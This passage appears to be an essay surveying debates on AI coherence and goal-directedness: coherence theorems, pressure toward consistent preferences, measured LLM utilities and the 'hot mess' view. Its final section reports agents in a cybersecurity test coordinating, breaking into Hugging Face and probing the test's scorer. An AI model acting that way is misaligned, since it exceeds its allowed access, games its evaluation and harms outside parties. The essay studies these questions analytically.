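Some readers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They defend the looser claim that an agent avoiding a particular kind of loss will have a matching kind of consistency. His argument doesn't refute this claim, which is enough to explain why the stamp collector should change her behavior. But the claim doesn't imply that a capable agent will have one utility function covering everything.

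If Thornley is right, researchers cannot infer from a model's growing ability that its preferences will become complete. They have to measure completeness, but forced choices can make a gap in preferences look like indifference. Such choices may therefore hide incompleteness, which on his argument is the departure from expected utility that least harms a capable agent.

### Pressure towards coherence

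In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview from AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, accepts this too. But Grace thinks Shah's argument leaves out probability, because coherence could make goal-directed behaviour much more likely without making any other behaviour impossible.

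She also argues that a creature can look coherent from the outside while its motives conflict. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, a creature with conflicting motives has a reason to change, even if some utility function fits everything it has done so far.

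In her example, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount that restricts the membership to evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The assistant might have wanted this exact sequence. But if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, its own preferences give it a reason to become more consistent.

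Grace describes several pressures toward coherence. An agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it or select better versions, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She expects a corrected agent to resemble the original, with fewer conflicts among its preferences. For example, an agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated preference, such as one for dolphin rides. It would also waste less and so have a greater effect in one direction, as a car gets further when two people with different destinations stop taking turns driving.

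Grace presents these as plausible guesses and doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still break the rules in well-known ways. For example, many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice just removes an 89% chance of one million from both options in the first, so switching violates independence. Grace adds that her argument may not apply at all to a system that only has behavioral tendencies and nothing like preferences.

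The pressure on language models to be coherent probably depends on what developers train them to do. A coding agent that undoes its own work wastes steps and fails the task, so training on finished tasks should discourage this. But no ordinary task makes a model trade kayaks for pandas and pandas for policies, so training wouldn't penalize circular preferences among them. Training should therefore make models consistent in pursuing a task sooner than in ranking states of the world. Much of the pressure would also come from developers rewarding results, rather than from coherence alone. Defenders of the original argument often reply that developers already reward results, but that is a claim about the AI industry that a theorem can't settle.

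### Predicting at four distances

A goal is useful for prediction when it carries over to situations unlike the ones that revealed it. If a friend says she wants to run a marathon, that helps predict both her answer to the next question about sport and what time she gets up. The evidence on language models covers situations at four levels of difference from the original question.

| What someone wants to predict | Evidence |
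|---|---|
| Another question of the same kind | Fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices. |
| A graded variant of the same options | On average, 59.5% of win-rate curves on the ladders never dipped. |
| Conduct in a different task | Texts for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of untied comparisons. |
| Failure on a long task | Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. |

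These percentages come from different models and have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. They do suggest how much someone can infer from a ranking.

The intentional stance works for predictions close to the original test. Assuming that GPT-4o prefers some outcomes to others is an easy and accurate way to predict how it will choose between a new pair. The rival explanation, that it repeats common opinion, may predict its choices equally well. To compare the two, researchers could predict one model's choices from another model's utilities or from a survey of people. If those predictions were nearly as accurate as ones based on the model's own utilities, attributing values to that particular model would add little.

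The ladders show that a ranking is less reliable when the options differ only slightly. Anyone relying on a model's choice between two similar policies should test that choice directly, several times and with the options in both orders. This result doesn't favour either explanation, because someone with real goals and someone repeating an opinion could both be vague about small differences.

The writing experiment better distinguishes goals from opinions. An agent that wanted to save the pandas would try to win the money for them, whereas one that only had a favourable opinion of pandas could write the same essay for any sponsor. The models behaved like the second agent. The models that Slama and colleagues tested did apply their opinions to a closely related task, recommending donations to the entities they had ranked highly. The ranking therefore helps predict what a model will advise,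 but so far it does little to predict how hard the model will work.

Little evidence connects a model's ranking of outcomes to the mistakes it makes. Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model repeats its mistakes, but nobody used the ranking to predict which mistakes it would make.

The intentional stance can still work for long tasks. People who watch a coding agent can often predict its next step by assuming it wants the tests to pass. However, that goal comes from the user's request and doesn't appear in a ranking of 500 world events. For current models, the goals that best predict behaviour may mostly be ones that someone has just assigned.

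### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

In 2025, a team led by Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind measured goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given. It is hard to tell whether a model isn't trying or isn't able, so the team tested the abilities a task needs in separate subtasks, then compared the model's result on the whole task with what those abilities should allow.

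Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from a set of blocks. Separate tests show that it can measure blocks and choose among them well enough to reach 90% of the greatest possible height, while choosing at random would reach 50%. If the model's tower reaches 74%, its score is 60%, because it covered 24 of the 40 points between random choice and its full ability. A weaker model that could reach only 70% would score 100% if it did so, despite building a shorter tower.

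The team tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on gathering information, mental effort and carrying out plans. Most models didn't fully use their abilities. A model's score for how fully it used them was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance on the tasks, so the score seems to measure something beyond skill. Prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference.

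These results partly fit the writing experiment, in which an instruction to make maximum effort improved the text. In both cases, the models had ability they were not using. But the 2025 tests assigned goals in the prompt, so they do not show whether a model pursues goals of its own. The models are also more than a year old, so the results do not show how newer agents would score. The method could be extended by replacing the assigned goal with an outcome from the model's own ranking and checking whether the model then uses more of its ability.

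### Rewriting values or preventing accidents

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that developers should examine and control a model's utilities directly, since training it to give acceptable answers might leave its underlying values in place. They made a first attempt at this by retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly. The evidence supports checking models for biased rankings, because a bias can affect the advice they give. There is less evidence that changing a ranking would change what a model tries to achieve, and the retrained model's open-ended answers didn't follow its new utilities closely.

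Sohl-Dickstein draws the opposite lesson from the hot mess theory. He expects the failures of very capable systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. He also thinks they are less likely to come as a surprise, because an incoherent system would misbehave visibly throughout its development, whereas one with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until the difference mattered.

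In a blog post about their experiments, Hägele and colleagues describe an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. They recommend focusing relatively more on flaws in training, such as rewards a model can earn without doing what its developers wanted, and less on restraining a perfect optimizer. That advice assumes that results from exam questions and coding tests also apply to systems with much more freedom to act.

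Critics answer that developers are selecting against this kind of disorder. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points to the effort that AI companies put into solving difficult problems over long periods. A commenter on the post argued that solving a new problem requires combining many steps, and that a system that can't keep them consistent won't reach the solution. Companies measure progress by the length of the tasks their models complete, so on this view they are in effect selecting for consistency.

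Another commenter in the same discussion distinguished organization within a project from having a single goal across projects, which both sides tend to conflate. A person can become better at mathematics and take up acrobatics, organizing each project well, without the two serving any larger purpose. Selection for long tasks would produce organization within each project but need not produce a single goal that spans all of them. The commenter also thought that an AI much more capable than people would be dangerous even if it were a hot mess by its own standards.

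A single project can involve a great deal of organization among AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

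The intentional stance describes this conduct much better than a theory of scattered mistakes, since hundreds of agents worked towards the same thing. The conduct also fits the warning from Hägele and colleagues about flawed rewards, because one would expect systems trained on scores to take an interest in the scorer. One incident can't show how often such behaviour occurs, and about 500 agents didn't take part. But the aim seems to have come from the test itself, so a ranking of world events would probably not have predicted it.
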